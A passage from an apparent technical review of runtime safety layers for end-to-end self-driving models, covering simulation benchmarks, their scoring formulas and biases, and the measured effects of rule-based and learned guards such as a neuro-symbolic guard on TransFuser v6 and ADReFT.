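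These pairs are useful for testing a safety layer because the right response varies. In some altered scenes the change is harmless, such as a traffic cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing on the pavement, and a layer that brakes there has intervened unnecessarily. In others, trucks or hay bales block the whole road and the car has to stop and wait. In one such scene, TransFuser++, a model that uses cameras and lidar, detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive on at full speed. A layer that checked the plan against the model's own detections could have prevented that crash. It would probably not have helped with a wall printed with a picture of a road. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero in that scenario, and some of them mistook the picture for more road.

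Any CARLA result also depends on where the layer gets its information. The simulator records the exact position of every object, and an experimenter can pass these positions to the layer. CARLA's official leaderboard bans this for competitors, but a research test may allow it. A layer that receives exact positions can't miss the objects that the model misses, so the test will overstate how well the layer would work with real sensors.

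The software that turns the plan into steering can also distort a model's score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes discards the model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half the frames. When they switched this behaviour off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of another model, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors, held 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6.

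The default controller is in effect a hidden second layer, because it can override the planned path. If a safety layer changes the path to swerve around an obstacle, the controller may make the turn shallower and cause the crash that the layer's path would have avoided. Experimenters should turn off this override when testing the model both with and without its safety layer.

### Real streets, rebuilt

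CARLA's images look artificial, so several groups reconstruct real streets from sensor recordings and render them from the simulated car's position. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for crash tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. In each test, the simulated car will hit another vehicle after about four seconds unless it changes speed or course. The other vehicle may be stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. Two end-to-end models failed badly even though they perceived the vehicle accurately, and a safety layer should be able to catch this kind of failure.

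NeuroNCAP tests coverage well but false alarms poorly. Every scene contains a real threat, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a layer for intervening too readily. The designers also removed all other moving vehicles, so there is no traffic behind the car when it brakes. There are no pedestrians, because the renderer handles only rigid objects. *Gen-NCAP*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, extends the range of hazards by generating objects from text prompts and placing them in real scenes. It has 300 interactive scenarios covering eight types of rare case.

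AlpaSim, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a more general simulator for end-to-end models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a test in which only the source of the images changed, from a reconstruction of the street to a generative model. The traffic, the physics and each scene's starting state stayed the same, so any difference in the driving came from the images. A safety layer could be tested the same way. However, in the AlpaSim competition that *Lao Siji* (2026) entered, the other road users replay their recorded movements, which is a problem for any car that brakes because they don't react to it.

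Rebuilt scenes are also less accurate away from the recorded path. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AETHER* with the models' own object detectors. Even on the recorded path, UniAD's detection score was 0.265 with rendered images, compared with 0.380 with real ones. Moving the car sideways lowered the score only slightly further, up to a limit of three metres. The limit for VAD was about two metres. The AETHER simulator marks as untrustworthy every moment when the car is beyond these limits or turned more than ten degrees from the recorded heading.

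This problem will affect layers that swerve more than layers that only brake. A braking car stays on the recorded path, while changing lanes moves it about 3.5 metres and may turn it past the ten-degree limit. If the model then drives badly, the cause may be the model or the images. UniAD's driving score in AETHER fell from 0.52 to 0.25 when the car started three metres off the path, and lost detections did not explain the drop.

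| Setting | What the model receives | Other road users | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Real images, once | Replayed | 4 seconds |
| nuPlan | True object positions and a map | Replayed or reactive | Short recorded scenes |
| BridgeSim | Rendered images | Replayed, reactive or hostile | 4 to 16 seconds in the main tests |
| Bench2Drive | Game-engine images | Reactive | About 150 metres |
| Fail2Drive | Game-engine images | Reactive | 219 metres on average |
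| NeuroNCAP | Images of rebuilt streets | One vehicle on a collision course | Impact due after about 4 seconds |
| AlpaSim competition | Images of rebuilt streets | Replayed | Recorded scenes |
| AETHER | Images and lidar of rebuilt streets | Replayed or reactive | Recorded scenes |

The settings also differ in how repeatable their results are. A fixed plan in NAVSIM gets practically the same score every time. Closed-loop runs vary because a small difference early on can change the rest of the run. When Li and colleagues repeated identical runs in AETHER, 5 to 6 per cent of episodes changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse. If a model has a few fewer crashes with a safety layer in a single run, the difference may therefore be due to chance. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every model three times because of this variation.

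### How the scores work

CARLA and Bench2Drive calculate a Driving Score for each route and average it over all routes:

Driving Score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route completed, and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Two versions of P are in use. In the older one, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number. CARLA's own leaderboard switched in March 2025 to

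P = 1 / (1 + the sum of all infraction coefficients)

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty coefficients at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic adds as much as 0.40 each time the car completes a quarter of the route. *Bench2Drive* is based on CARLA's version 2.0, according to its public leaderboard, and Wang and colleagues report that its penalties are multiplied together, so its scores aren't comparable with those from Leaderboard 2.1.

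| Infractions on a route | P in Bench2Drive | P in CARLA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian hit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One vehicle hit | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| One red light | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Three vehicles hit | 0.22 | 0.32 |

CARLA made the change because competitors had learned to raise their scores by stopping on purpose. Suppose a model hits one vehicle in every tenth of a long route. Under the old rule, it would score 7.2 if it stopped after two tenths and 0.6 if it drove to the end. Under the new rule, the scores would be 8.3 and 12.5. A safety layer that stops the car for good on a long, difficult route could therefore raise the car's score under the old rule even if the layer could not recognise danger.

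Success Rate is the share of routes that the car completes without a disqualifying infraction. Fail2Drive also reports the harmonic mean of the two measures, which stays low if either of them is low:

HM = 2 × Driving Score × Success Rate / (Driving Score + Success Rate)

Even within Bench2Drive, researchers score slow driving differently, and this choice alone may make a cautious safety layer look good or bad. Some multiply the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. Others follow the benchmark's own protocol, which moves slowness into a separate efficiency measure and relaxes the time limit. The model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the first rule and 73.9 under the second. In Fail2Drive, an older model called TCP has a Success Rate of 39.1 per cent on the familiar routes but a Driving Score of only 24.7. A route without penalties scores 100, so if no successful route had been penalised,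 the average would be at least 39.1. Some successful routes must therefore have carried penalties, most likely for slowness.

NAVSIM's PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, has a different structure:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures the car's progress as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car would soon collide with something at its current speed and heading. C is 0 if the car accelerates or brakes too harshly. NAVSIM's second version adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and ignores violations that the human driver also committed.

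### When a crash outscores a safe stop

Bench2Drive can score a car that crashes above one that stops safely. A car that hits another vehicle, drives on and finishes the route earns 100 × 0.60 = 60 points. If a safety layer instead stops the car safely halfway and it never sets off again, it earns 50 × 1 = 50 points. CARLA's current formula gives 58.8 and 50, which is the same order. A car that hit a pedestrian and drove on to the finish would tie with the stopped car at 50. Success Rate doesn't separate the cars either, because all of them fail.

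The effect persists over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model without a safety layer finishes all 100 routes, driving 80 perfectly and hitting one vehicle on each of the other 20. The table shows how different layers would change its scores under Bench2Drive's rules if every permanent stop came halfway along the route and slowness carried no penalty.

| System | Routes with a collision | Driving Score | Success Rate | Harmonic mean |
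|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 | 92 | 80% | 85.6 |
| Layer turns every crash into a permanent stop | 0 | 90 | 80% | 84.7 |
| The same layer also stops on 5 safe routes | 0 | 87.5 | 75% | 80.8 |
| Layer prevents every crash and the car then finishes | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The second layer prevents every collision but makes all three scores worse. A developer who tuned it for the Driving Score would make it intervene less, and some of the collisions would return.

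NAVSIM has the opposite bias. A car that brakes gently to a stop, makes no progress and passes every other check scores 7/12, or 0.58, while one that causes a crash with another road user scores zero. If the stopping car brakes hard enough to fail the comfort check, it still scores 0.42. The run ends after four seconds, so a car that would have blocked the road for ten minutes scores no lower than one that was about to move off.

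Among the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared, SafeDrive ranked first for collision avoidance and third on the PDM score in NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the lower rank to its caution, and in particular to penalties for slow driving. However, they also say that the protocol behind these results excludes slowness from the Driving Score and relaxes the time limit, so the cause is still uncertain. A safety layer that makes a model more cautious could produce the same pattern.

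### When replayed traffic hits a braking car

Replayed traffic can't react to what the simulated car does. Suppose a recorded car follows 22.5 metres behind the simulated one, both at 15 metres per second, and the safety layer gently slows the simulated car to 12 metres per second. A human driver behind it would slow down too, but the replayed car keeps to its recording and hits the simulated car in under ten seconds.

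Li and colleagues ran four models through 656 matched episodes in AETHER, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that brake for obstacles. With the braking cars, collisions that weren't the model's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes, and only 6 per cent followed braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. A safety layer can therefore cause these artefacts without braking sharply, just by making the car slower than the original driver was. Collisions that were the model's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

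Neither obvious way of counting collisions solves the problem. Counting every collision in replayed traffic penalises a layer for crashes that an ordinary driver behind would have avoided, while counting only those that are the car's fault omits real rear-end crashes caused by needless braking. Li and colleagues also never treat a stationary car as at fault, so their count would leave out a side-on collision with a car that the layer had stopped in the middle of a junction.

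Reactive traffic is the better choice, but it may avoid crashes that real traffic would not. Simulated drivers usually follow a formula that makes them watch the car ahead and brake in time, while real drivers are sometimes distracted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their traffic behaves like real traffic. An experimenter can at least run the layer in both reactive and non-reactive traffic and report rear-end crashes separately. The hardest braking with a car close behind is also worth reporting, whether or not it led to a crash.

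### When the layer uses the formula that grades it

The PDM score is named after a planner that generates several candidate plans, simulates each one and follows the one with the highest score. NAVSIM grades models with the same scoring function, which is also a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. A safety layer could easily work like the planner, by scoring the model's candidate plans with the PDM formula and choosing the best.

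A safety layer that judges planned trajectories with the PDM score's own formula would probably raise that score a great deal. The improvement would be evidence that the layer can detect objects and forecast their movements well enough to predict the score. It would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the layer would share the formula's errors. For instance, NAVSIM ignores some collisions in which the car is stationary, so the layer would not account for the risk of stopping where another car might run into it. If the experimenter also gave the layer the true positions of all objects and the recorded future of the traffic, the improvement would no longer be evidence that the layer can detect or forecast anything.

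The remedy is to grade the layer on a measure it doesn't calculate. For example, a layer that selects plans by PDM score could be tested on NeuroNCAP's collision scenes or Fail2Drive's altered hazards by counting actual impacts. A layer built on a minimum following distance also needs a different measure if the benchmark gauges danger by counting violations of that distance.

### What to report beside the score

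A combined score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with collisions. Zhao and colleagues added a set of runtime corrections to a model called RAP, including a step that re-scores its candidate plans as it drives. In reactive traffic, RAP's overall score rose from 60 to 79. Its penalty for causing collisions fell only from 2.3 to 1.7 points, while its penalty for leaving the drivable area fell from 11.2 to 1.4. It also got further along its routes. These gains are worthwhile, but a reader who saw only the overall score might think the corrections prevented many more collisions than they did.

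The following results, for the model with and without the layer, would let a reader see what the layer changed:

- Collisions by type, with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects counted separately, and rear-end crashes soon after an intervention listed on their own. The count should include collisions for which the rules don't blame the car.
- The speed of each impact, because a layer that brakes too late to avoid a crash may still make it survivable. NeuroNCAP awards 5 points for avoiding the collision and otherwise 4 × (1 − impact speed / speed without any action), with a minimum of zero. If the car would have hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second and the layer cuts this to 4, the score is 2.4.
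- Stalls, meaning how often the car stops without good reason, for how long, and whether it sets off again. CARLA ends a route after 180 seconds without any action from the car, so a short benchmark can record a stall simply as an incomplete route.
- Unneeded interventions per kilometre. A simulator allows a check that is impossible on the road: the experimenter saves the scene at the moment of the intervention, then runs it again from there with the layer switched off to see whether the model gets through safely. Where the traffic behaves randomly, the rerun needs several repeats.
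- Comfort per metre driven. Bench2Drive's own comfort measure divides the drive into one-second pieces, and a stationary car passes in every piece. Across eight models, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between this measure and time spent standing still, so a layer that left the car stuck would appear to make the ride smoother. When they measured comfort by distance instead, the correlation dropped to 0.06.

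## What happens when fixed rules correct a trained model's commands?

When Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added five fixed rules to a frozen driving model, its collisions fell by almost half on unfamiliar hazards. The car also drove more slowly, ran out of time more often and scored worse on familiar hazards. These drawbacks depend partly on the rules and partly on how the safety layer handles a command that breaks them.

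### Four ways to change a rejected plan

Suppose a delivery van has stopped half across the lane, and the model plans to drive straight on. A layer that recognises the danger can correct the plan in four ways:

- Switch to a fallback and brake to a stop behind the van.
- Project the model's command onto the nearest one that the rules allow, which here means less throttle or more brake.
- Optimise a new path that stays close to the model's plan but bends round the van.
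- Raise the cost of every candidate path that hits the van, if the planner compares candidates by cost, and let it choose again.

Switching depends least on the model because the fallback ignores the model's output, but it also discards anything useful in the plan, such as a swerve that was nearly good enough. Projection keeps whatever the rules allow, so the model still steers if only the throttle is unsafe. But limiting the next command can't produce a path around the van, so the car stays behind it unless the model outputs such a path.

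An optimiser can find the way round by itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, passed a network's waypoints to a controller that looks for the cheapest path over a short horizon. Straying from the waypoints adds to the cost, and so do large or abrupt control inputs. Each obstacle adds a repulsion term:

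K / (x²/a² + y²/b²)

Here x and y are the car's distances from the obstacle, measured along and across it, and a and b are half the obstacle's length and width. K sets the strength of the repulsion and is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. As the car moves from open road into a junction, the repulsion triples and the weight on following the network's path falls to a third, so the car can leave that path more easily. Even then, repulsion only adds to the cost that the optimiser minimises. The optimiser can accept a near miss if every alternative has a higher cost, and the formula does not forbid a collision.

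Some optimisers don't consider obstacles. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, kept the last point of each plan fixed and moved only the waypoints before it. Their method balances smoothness, gentle turns and closeness to the original plan, and takes about 21 milliseconds. It improved all six models tested, in two simulators. In HUGSIM, which rebuilds real streets, the VaVAM model's overall score rose from 18.1 to 31.0. On part of that test set, 44 per cent of VaVAM's planned waypoints broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning before optimisation, and none did afterwards.

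If the plan ends inside the van, this method produces a smooth path into the van. The result still matters for judging safety layers, because a layer that rewrites paths may prevent crashes simply by giving the car paths that are easier to follow, whatever its hazard rules contribute. Experimenters can check for this by running the optimiser with the hazard rules switched off.

Cost repair works only with a planner that assigns costs. The one in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* by Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) samples 512 paths that the car could physically follow and predicts a cost between 0 and 100 for each path at every time step. An outside source, such as a radio message from a traffic light, supplies a penalty E between 0 and 1:

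repaired cost = (1 − E) × predicted cost + E × 100

The planner then blends the best-scoring paths within each of 16 groups of similar manoeuvres and picks the best group. Abouelazm and colleagues illustrate the repair with one scene at a red light. Another planner, SparseDrive, offered only a few candidates, all of which entered the junction, so re-ranking them couldn't help. Their own planner's larger set included paths that obeyed the light. They give no figures for how often the repair works.

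Raising a cost is also weaker than forbidding a path, because the planner by default averages the cost over the whole plan. Suppose a path has a cost of 20 at each of six time steps and enters the junction only at the last step. The repair raises its average cost from 20 to 33, so the planner would still choose it over a lawful path with an average cost of 40.

### What the neuro-symbolic guard reads

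The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built uses projection. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network describes the scene and explicit rules reason about the description. The network is TransFuser v6, which Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, trained to drive in CARLA with cameras, lidar and radar. In every control cycle, the guard reads the proposed command and four descriptions of the scene:

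- detected objects, with their positions, classes and confidence levels
- a labelled map of the surroundings as seen from above
- radar returns, which give the range of an object and its speed towards or away from the car
- the waypoints that the model plans to follow.

TransFuser v6 already outputs these signals, so the guard needs no training or learned parts of its own. A model that outputs only commands would need extra outputs before it could use the guard.

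Five rules limit the model's command based on the scene. Four limit throttle and braking, one each for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, and pedestrians in or about to enter the area ahead. The fifth narrows the permitted steering range as speed rises, so that the car doesn't lose grip in a fast turn.

### The corridor and its two detection channels

The guard's obstacle rule joins the model's waypoints into a line and reacts only to obstacles within a corridor around it. Checking a fixed box in front of the car would be simpler, but the guard would then brake for cars parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. If the waypoints show that the model is already steering round something, the corridor narrows so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre. The drawback is that the guard checks a narrower area just when the car is passing close to an obstacle,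 and relies on the model to swerve widely enough.

Two channels detect obstacles in the corridor. One starts from the camera detections and adds speed from the radar. The other uses radar alone and treats any solid object as an obstacle, whatever its class, to cover things the network never learned to recognise, such as debris or an unfamiliar animal. Without the corridor, this second channel would make the car brake for every signpost and wall beside the road. The guard applies the stricter of the two channels' limits and briefly keeps a confirmed obstacle in memory if it vanishes for a moment.

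The rule calculates an RSS-style stopping margin for each obstacle and converts it into a limit on throttle and braking. It forbids throttle while an obstacle is in the corridor and not clearly pulling away, and a separate emergency limit takes over at close range.

### From a red light to a brake command

The guard writes a command as two numbers. The pedal value u runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the steering value s runs from −1 to 1. For a red light, let d be the distance to the stop line minus a safety buffer, a the braking rate that the rule assumes, v the car's speed and c a constant that converts a difference in speed into a pedal value. The fastest speed from which the car can stop in time is √(2ad), and the rule requires

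u ≤ (√(2ad) − v) / c

with the right-hand side cut off at −1 and 1. When the guard is unsure that the light is red, it applies a weaker limit.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with d at 8.1 metres, a at 5 metres per second squared and c at 5 metres per second. The safe speed is √81, or 9 metres per second, so u can be at most (9 − 10)/5 = −0.2. Suppose also that the steering rule allows values between −0.2 and 0.2 at this speed, and that the model proposes u = 0.4 and s = 0.3. The guard then solves a small quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear limits:

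minimise ½(u − 0.4)² + ½(s − 0.3)², such that u ≤ −0.2 and −0.2 ≤ s ≤ 0.2

The answer is u = −0.2 and s = 0.2. The car brakes lightly instead of accelerating and turns a little less sharply than the model commanded.

Each rule limits either the pedals or the steering, never both, so the guard can find the nearest allowed command without a solver by cutting each value back to its own limit. It would need to optimise the two together only if a rule linked them, for example by allowing less steering during hard braking. Under the current rules, the guard can't reduce braking to allow more steering, so it can't swerve.

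The example also shows a weakness in the formula. The limit turns negative only once the car is above the safe speed, meaning that braking at the assumed rate would no longer stop it within d. Even then, the rule applies only a fifth of full braking, so the car depends on the safety buffer, or on brakes stronger than assumed, to stop before the line. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as "safe by construction", but that holds only if the buffer and the constant c are well chosen.

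### Results on TransFuser v6

The main test used Fail2Drive's matched pairs of familiar and altered routes, with three runs of each route.

| Test | Driving Score, model alone | Driving Score with guard | Success Rate, model alone | Success Rate with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, altered routes | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
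| Bench2Drive | 94.5 | 89 | 99.0% | 94.8% |

Collisions of every type became rarer. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent, with a fixed-object collision from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent, and with a vehicle collision from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. But the share with minimum-speed infractions rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

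The guard stopped the car in front of a Fail2Drive wall printed with a picture of a road. The radar channel detected a solid object where the camera channel detected nothing. In another scene, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane. No command along that path was safe, so the guard held the car still until time ran out.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also measured how much performance the model loses when the hazards change. The harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate dropped by 18.4 per cent between familiar and altered routes without the guard, and by 9.8 per cent with it. The drop is smaller partly because the guarded car drove worse on the familiar routes. If it had matched the unguarded model's score there, the drop would have been 12.1 per cent.

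On familiar routes, Driving Score fell by 3.5 points with the guard, which suggests that the guard intervened where the model needed no help, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. The paper also argues that a safety constraint should help only on unfamiliar routes, since it stays inactive when the model is right, but an inactive guard would have left the scores on familiar routes unchanged.

### A borrowed baseline

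The paper presents the test as a paired comparison of the same weights with and without the guard. However, the team took the unguarded Fail2Drive scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard and ran only the guarded tests itself. Differences in software, random seeds or scoring could therefore account for part of any change.

The gain in Success Rate on altered routes, 10.6 percentage points or about 32 more successes in 300 runs, is probably too large to be explained by chance alone. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points. But each route was run three times, and runs of the same route are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The half-point change in Driving Score on the altered routes and the one-point change in Success Rate on the familiar ones are too small to mean much.

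The changes in infractions don't fully explain the gain in successes, either. Collisions fell by 12 percentage points across the three types, while timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. Successes should therefore have risen by 4 to 7 points, but they rose by 10.6. Fewer infractions of other kinds might explain the difference, or some timeouts may have occurred on routes that also had a collision. The borrowed baseline is another possible cause.

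The Bench2Drive results are another reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues report a Success Rate of 86.8 per cent for the best version of TransFuser v6, while the guard paper reports 99.0 for the model alone. The Driving Scores are close, at 95.2 and 94.5, so the two teams may have counted success differently. The model's weights are public, so researchers could settle this by running both versions on one machine with one scoring script.

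### Is the Driving Score at fault?

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the flat Driving Score to the metric. A crash can score higher than a safe stop under Bench2Drive's rules, and we can estimate from the infraction counts how much this affected the result.

*Supplementary Material for LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues) lists the factors that multiply the score after a collision: 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. If every route on which the guard prevented a collision had then been perfect, the Driving Score on altered routes would have risen by 3.3 × 0.50 + 1.4 × 0.40 + 7.3 × 0.35, or about 4.8 points. It rose by 0.5, so delays and other losses reduced the gain by roughly 4.3 points.

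Timeouts could explain most of that. If each additional timeout ended a route halfway, they would lower the overall score by 2.5 to 4 points. Slow driving could also explain it. A minimum-speed infraction can remove up to 30 per cent of a route's score, and an additional 19.7 per cent of routes had one, which would lower the overall score by up to 5.9 points.

Bench2Drive's protocol, which Gerstenecker and colleagues adopted for Fail2Drive, isn't supposed to penalise slow driving. Yet the guarded car's Driving Score on familiar routes, 86.7, is below its Success Rate of 92.3 per cent, so, as with TCP, some successful routes must have lost points, most likely for slowness. The complaint about the metric may therefore be partly about how someone applied it. Rescoring the same runs without the minimum-speed penalty would separate the points lost for driving slowly from those lost for never arriving.

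Success Rate, which gives no credit for crashing and driving on, also fell on Bench2Drive, so the metric can't be the whole explanation. Failures there rose from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent of routes. A runtime layer can also raise the Driving Score. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), adding a runtime system to a model called BridgeDrive raised the Driving Score on Fail2Drive's altered routes from 81.9 to 88.9 and the Success Rate from 75 to 94 per cent, with no loss on familiar routes. The paper's baseline also comes from published results, so the exact gain is uncertain.

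Whether the guard is worth having depends on the metric. Suppose a car meets a mixture of familiar and altered hazards, and the scores in the table hold for each. The guard then raises the overall Success Rate if more than about 9 per cent of the hazards are altered, but it raises the overall Driving Score only if more than 87 per cent are. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues recommend that benchmarks treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. This would be an improvement as long as the benchmark still counted the stops.

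### Asking the model again

Some driving models are multimodal language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. A safety layer can correct them with an instruction. *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turns detected objects into true-or-false statements, such as "a bicycle ahead is approaching". Logical rules link these statements to permitted actions, such as slowing down or stopping. The layer weighs evidence from the last four time steps, so it can respond to a developing danger that a single image wouldn't reveal.

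If the model's answer breaks a rule, another language model phrases the rule as an instruction, and the driving model answers again. The new answer becomes the action, so the action can still break a rule.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with two blunter corrections, using a driving model called DriveLM and a set of recorded accident scenes.

| Response to a broken rule | Accident rate | Task score |
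|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 42.4 |
| Force a stop or slow down | 28.7% | 38.2 |
| Take the model's best remaining action | 40.3% | 51.2 |
| Instruct the model and ask again | 35.6% | 52.2 |

Forcing a stop prevented the most accidents, but it was the only correction that lowered the task score. The neuro-symbolic guard similarly reduced collisions but caused delays. However, the accident figures in this table come from the language model GPT-4o, which read the driving model's answers and judged whether they would end in a crash. Qwen-3, which also graded the answers, ranked the four options in the same order for accidents.

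In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the layer raised DriveLM's route success from 8.46 to 12.32 per cent, so the model still failed on nearly nine routes in ten. The layer also slowed decisions, raising the average time for each from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds on a server with eight data-centre graphics processors. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 27 metres in 1.77 seconds.

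## Can the layer learn when and how to intervene?

The guard on TransFuser v6 braked when the model needed no help and couldn't steer around obstacles, because its designers had written every limit by hand. The alternative is to train the layer on simulated crashes so it learns which situations end badly and which corrections help. One such layer prevented about half of the unsafe outcomes in its tests, and another prevented up to 90%. But both relied on exact object positions from the simulator, and both turned some safe drives into crashes.

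Describing such a layer requires both a repair rate and a retention rate. The repair rate is the share of scenes unsafe under the model alone that become safe with the layer, which is the layer's coverage counted in scenes. The retention rate is the share of originally safe scenes that stay safe. An unneeded intervention lowers the retention rate only if it makes a safe scene unsafe, so a layer that often brakes unnecessarily can still have a retention rate of 100 per cent.

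### Training on failed tests

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ADReFT*, trained a layer on scenarios collected by automated testing tools, some of which had ended in a collision. The layer's input is the position, heading and size of each nearby road user, together with points along the car's planned path. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, condenses this list into a summary of the scene. Two smaller networks use the summary:

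- The state monitor combines it with the driving system's command and outputs a danger score between 0 and 1. The same pedestrian should produce a high score if the car is accelerating and a low one if it is already braking hard.
- The decision adapter picks one of ten pedal values, from 0.8 for strong throttle to −1 for full braking.

Under a fixed rule, the layer replaces the original command only if the danger score is above a threshold and the adapter's pedal value is more cautious than the original. The layer can therefore slow the car but can't speed it up or steer it.

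Nobody had marked when each drive became dangerous, so Cheng and colleagues used coarse labels. They counted a frame as dangerous if it fell in the three seconds before a collision or if the nearest obstacle was less than a metre away. They set full braking as the correct response to every dangerous frame. After this first stage, the layer could recognise many dangerous moments but tended to brake fully in all of them.

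The second stage used reinforcement learning to adjust the decision adapter alone. The layer drove through the scenarios again, and each step earned

reward = (1 − danger score) × (1 − 0.5 × |original pedal value − new pedal value|)

with a penalty of 10 for a collision. Suppose the original pedal value is 0.6. At a danger score of 0.2, full braking earns 0.16 and easing off to 0.2 earns 0.64, so there is a clear incentive to be gentle. At a danger score of 0.9 the same two actions earn 0.02 and 0.08, and avoiding the collision penalty matters far more than the difference between them.

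### When to act, and what to do

Cheng and colleagues tested the layer in CARLA on two driving systems, Pylot, which is a chain of modules, and Roach, which is a neural network. Roach drives from the simulator's own record of the scene and never has to interpret a camera image, although they call it end-to-end. They tested each system in 200 scenarios in which it had collided and 200 in which it had not, covering turns, junctions, motorway exits and merging.

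They report that the layer repaired 85 per cent of collisions for Roach and 76 per cent for Pylot, after subtracting the scenes it newly broke. Before that subtraction, the repair rates were 90.5 and 78.5 per cent. The retention rates were 94.5 and 97.5 per cent. The simulator reliably reproduced each original collision on a rerun, so luck is unlikely to explain the repairs.

Variants of the layer show which part of the training mattered. These are the results for Roach:

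| When the layer acts | What it does | Collisions repaired | Safe scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Random pedal value | 27.0% | 6.5% |
| When a time-to-collision rule is broken | Pedal value from the same ten | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| When the trained monitor signals danger | Random pedal value | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| When the trained monitor signals danger | First training stage only | 87.5% | 12.0% |
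| When the trained monitor signals danger | Both training stages | 90.5% | 5.5% |

Most of the repairs came from knowing when to act. When the trained monitor decided when to intervene, even random pedal values repaired 80 per cent of the collisions. Choosing the action well mattered more in the safe scenes, where it reduced the number broken by two-thirds. The pattern was less clear for Pylot, where the second stage raised the repair rate from 72 to 78.5 per cent but broke five safe scenes, while the first stage alone broke none.

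The first row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the test itself. Random changes at random moments prevented more than a quarter of Roach's collisions, so many of these collisions must have depended on fine timing and could be avoided with a small disturbance. Hazards that persist until the car responds correctly would be harder to avoid.

Reinforcement learning without the first stage did badly, with a repair rate of 36.5 per cent for Roach. The layer is rewarded at every step where it leaves the command unchanged, and this version hardly intervened.

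### Why rare crashes make retention matter

Half of the scenes in this test ended in a collision without the layer, which is far from true of real driving. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, give the general condition for a net benefit, in a study of robot arms. Applied to driving scenes, the layer reduces the number of unsafe ones only if

repair rate × share of scenes unsafe without it > (1 − retention rate) × share of scenes safe without it

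Given the layer's results on Roach, the condition holds only if more than about 5.7 per cent of scenes, or one in 17, would end in a collision without it. For the time-to-collision rule, the threshold is about 4.9 per cent. The rule prevented far fewer collisions than the layer, but it caused collisions in 6 otherwise safe scenes, compared with the layer's 11. That difference could be due to chance.

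A car that crashed in one scene out of 17 would be unusable. However, the safe scenes in the test involved the same awkward manoeuvres as the collisions, so the layer would probably cause crashes in a much smaller share of ordinary scenes. Whether it would prevent more crashes than it caused depends on that share, which a test on difficult scenes can't measure.

### The states a model can handle

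Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, based a safety layer on the abilities of one model. They define two sets of states, where a state describes the car and its surroundings at one moment. The model's feasible set contains every state from which the model would keep the car safe forever without intervention. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions could bring the car safely back into it.

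The layer acts only in the recoverable set and is designed to return the car to a state the model can handle. Many safety filters are not designed to return the system to such a state, including the one that pushed Römer and colleagues' robot arms into positions that training had not covered.

Two calculations find the sets. Both are Bellman operators, which means that they update the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The first starts by marking every state without a crash as 1 and then repeats

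F(state) = 0 if the state is unsafe, otherwise F(next state under the model)

until nothing changes. The states still marked 1 form the feasible set. The second calculation is

G(state) = 1 if the state is feasible, 0 if it is unsafe, otherwise β × the largest G reachable in one step

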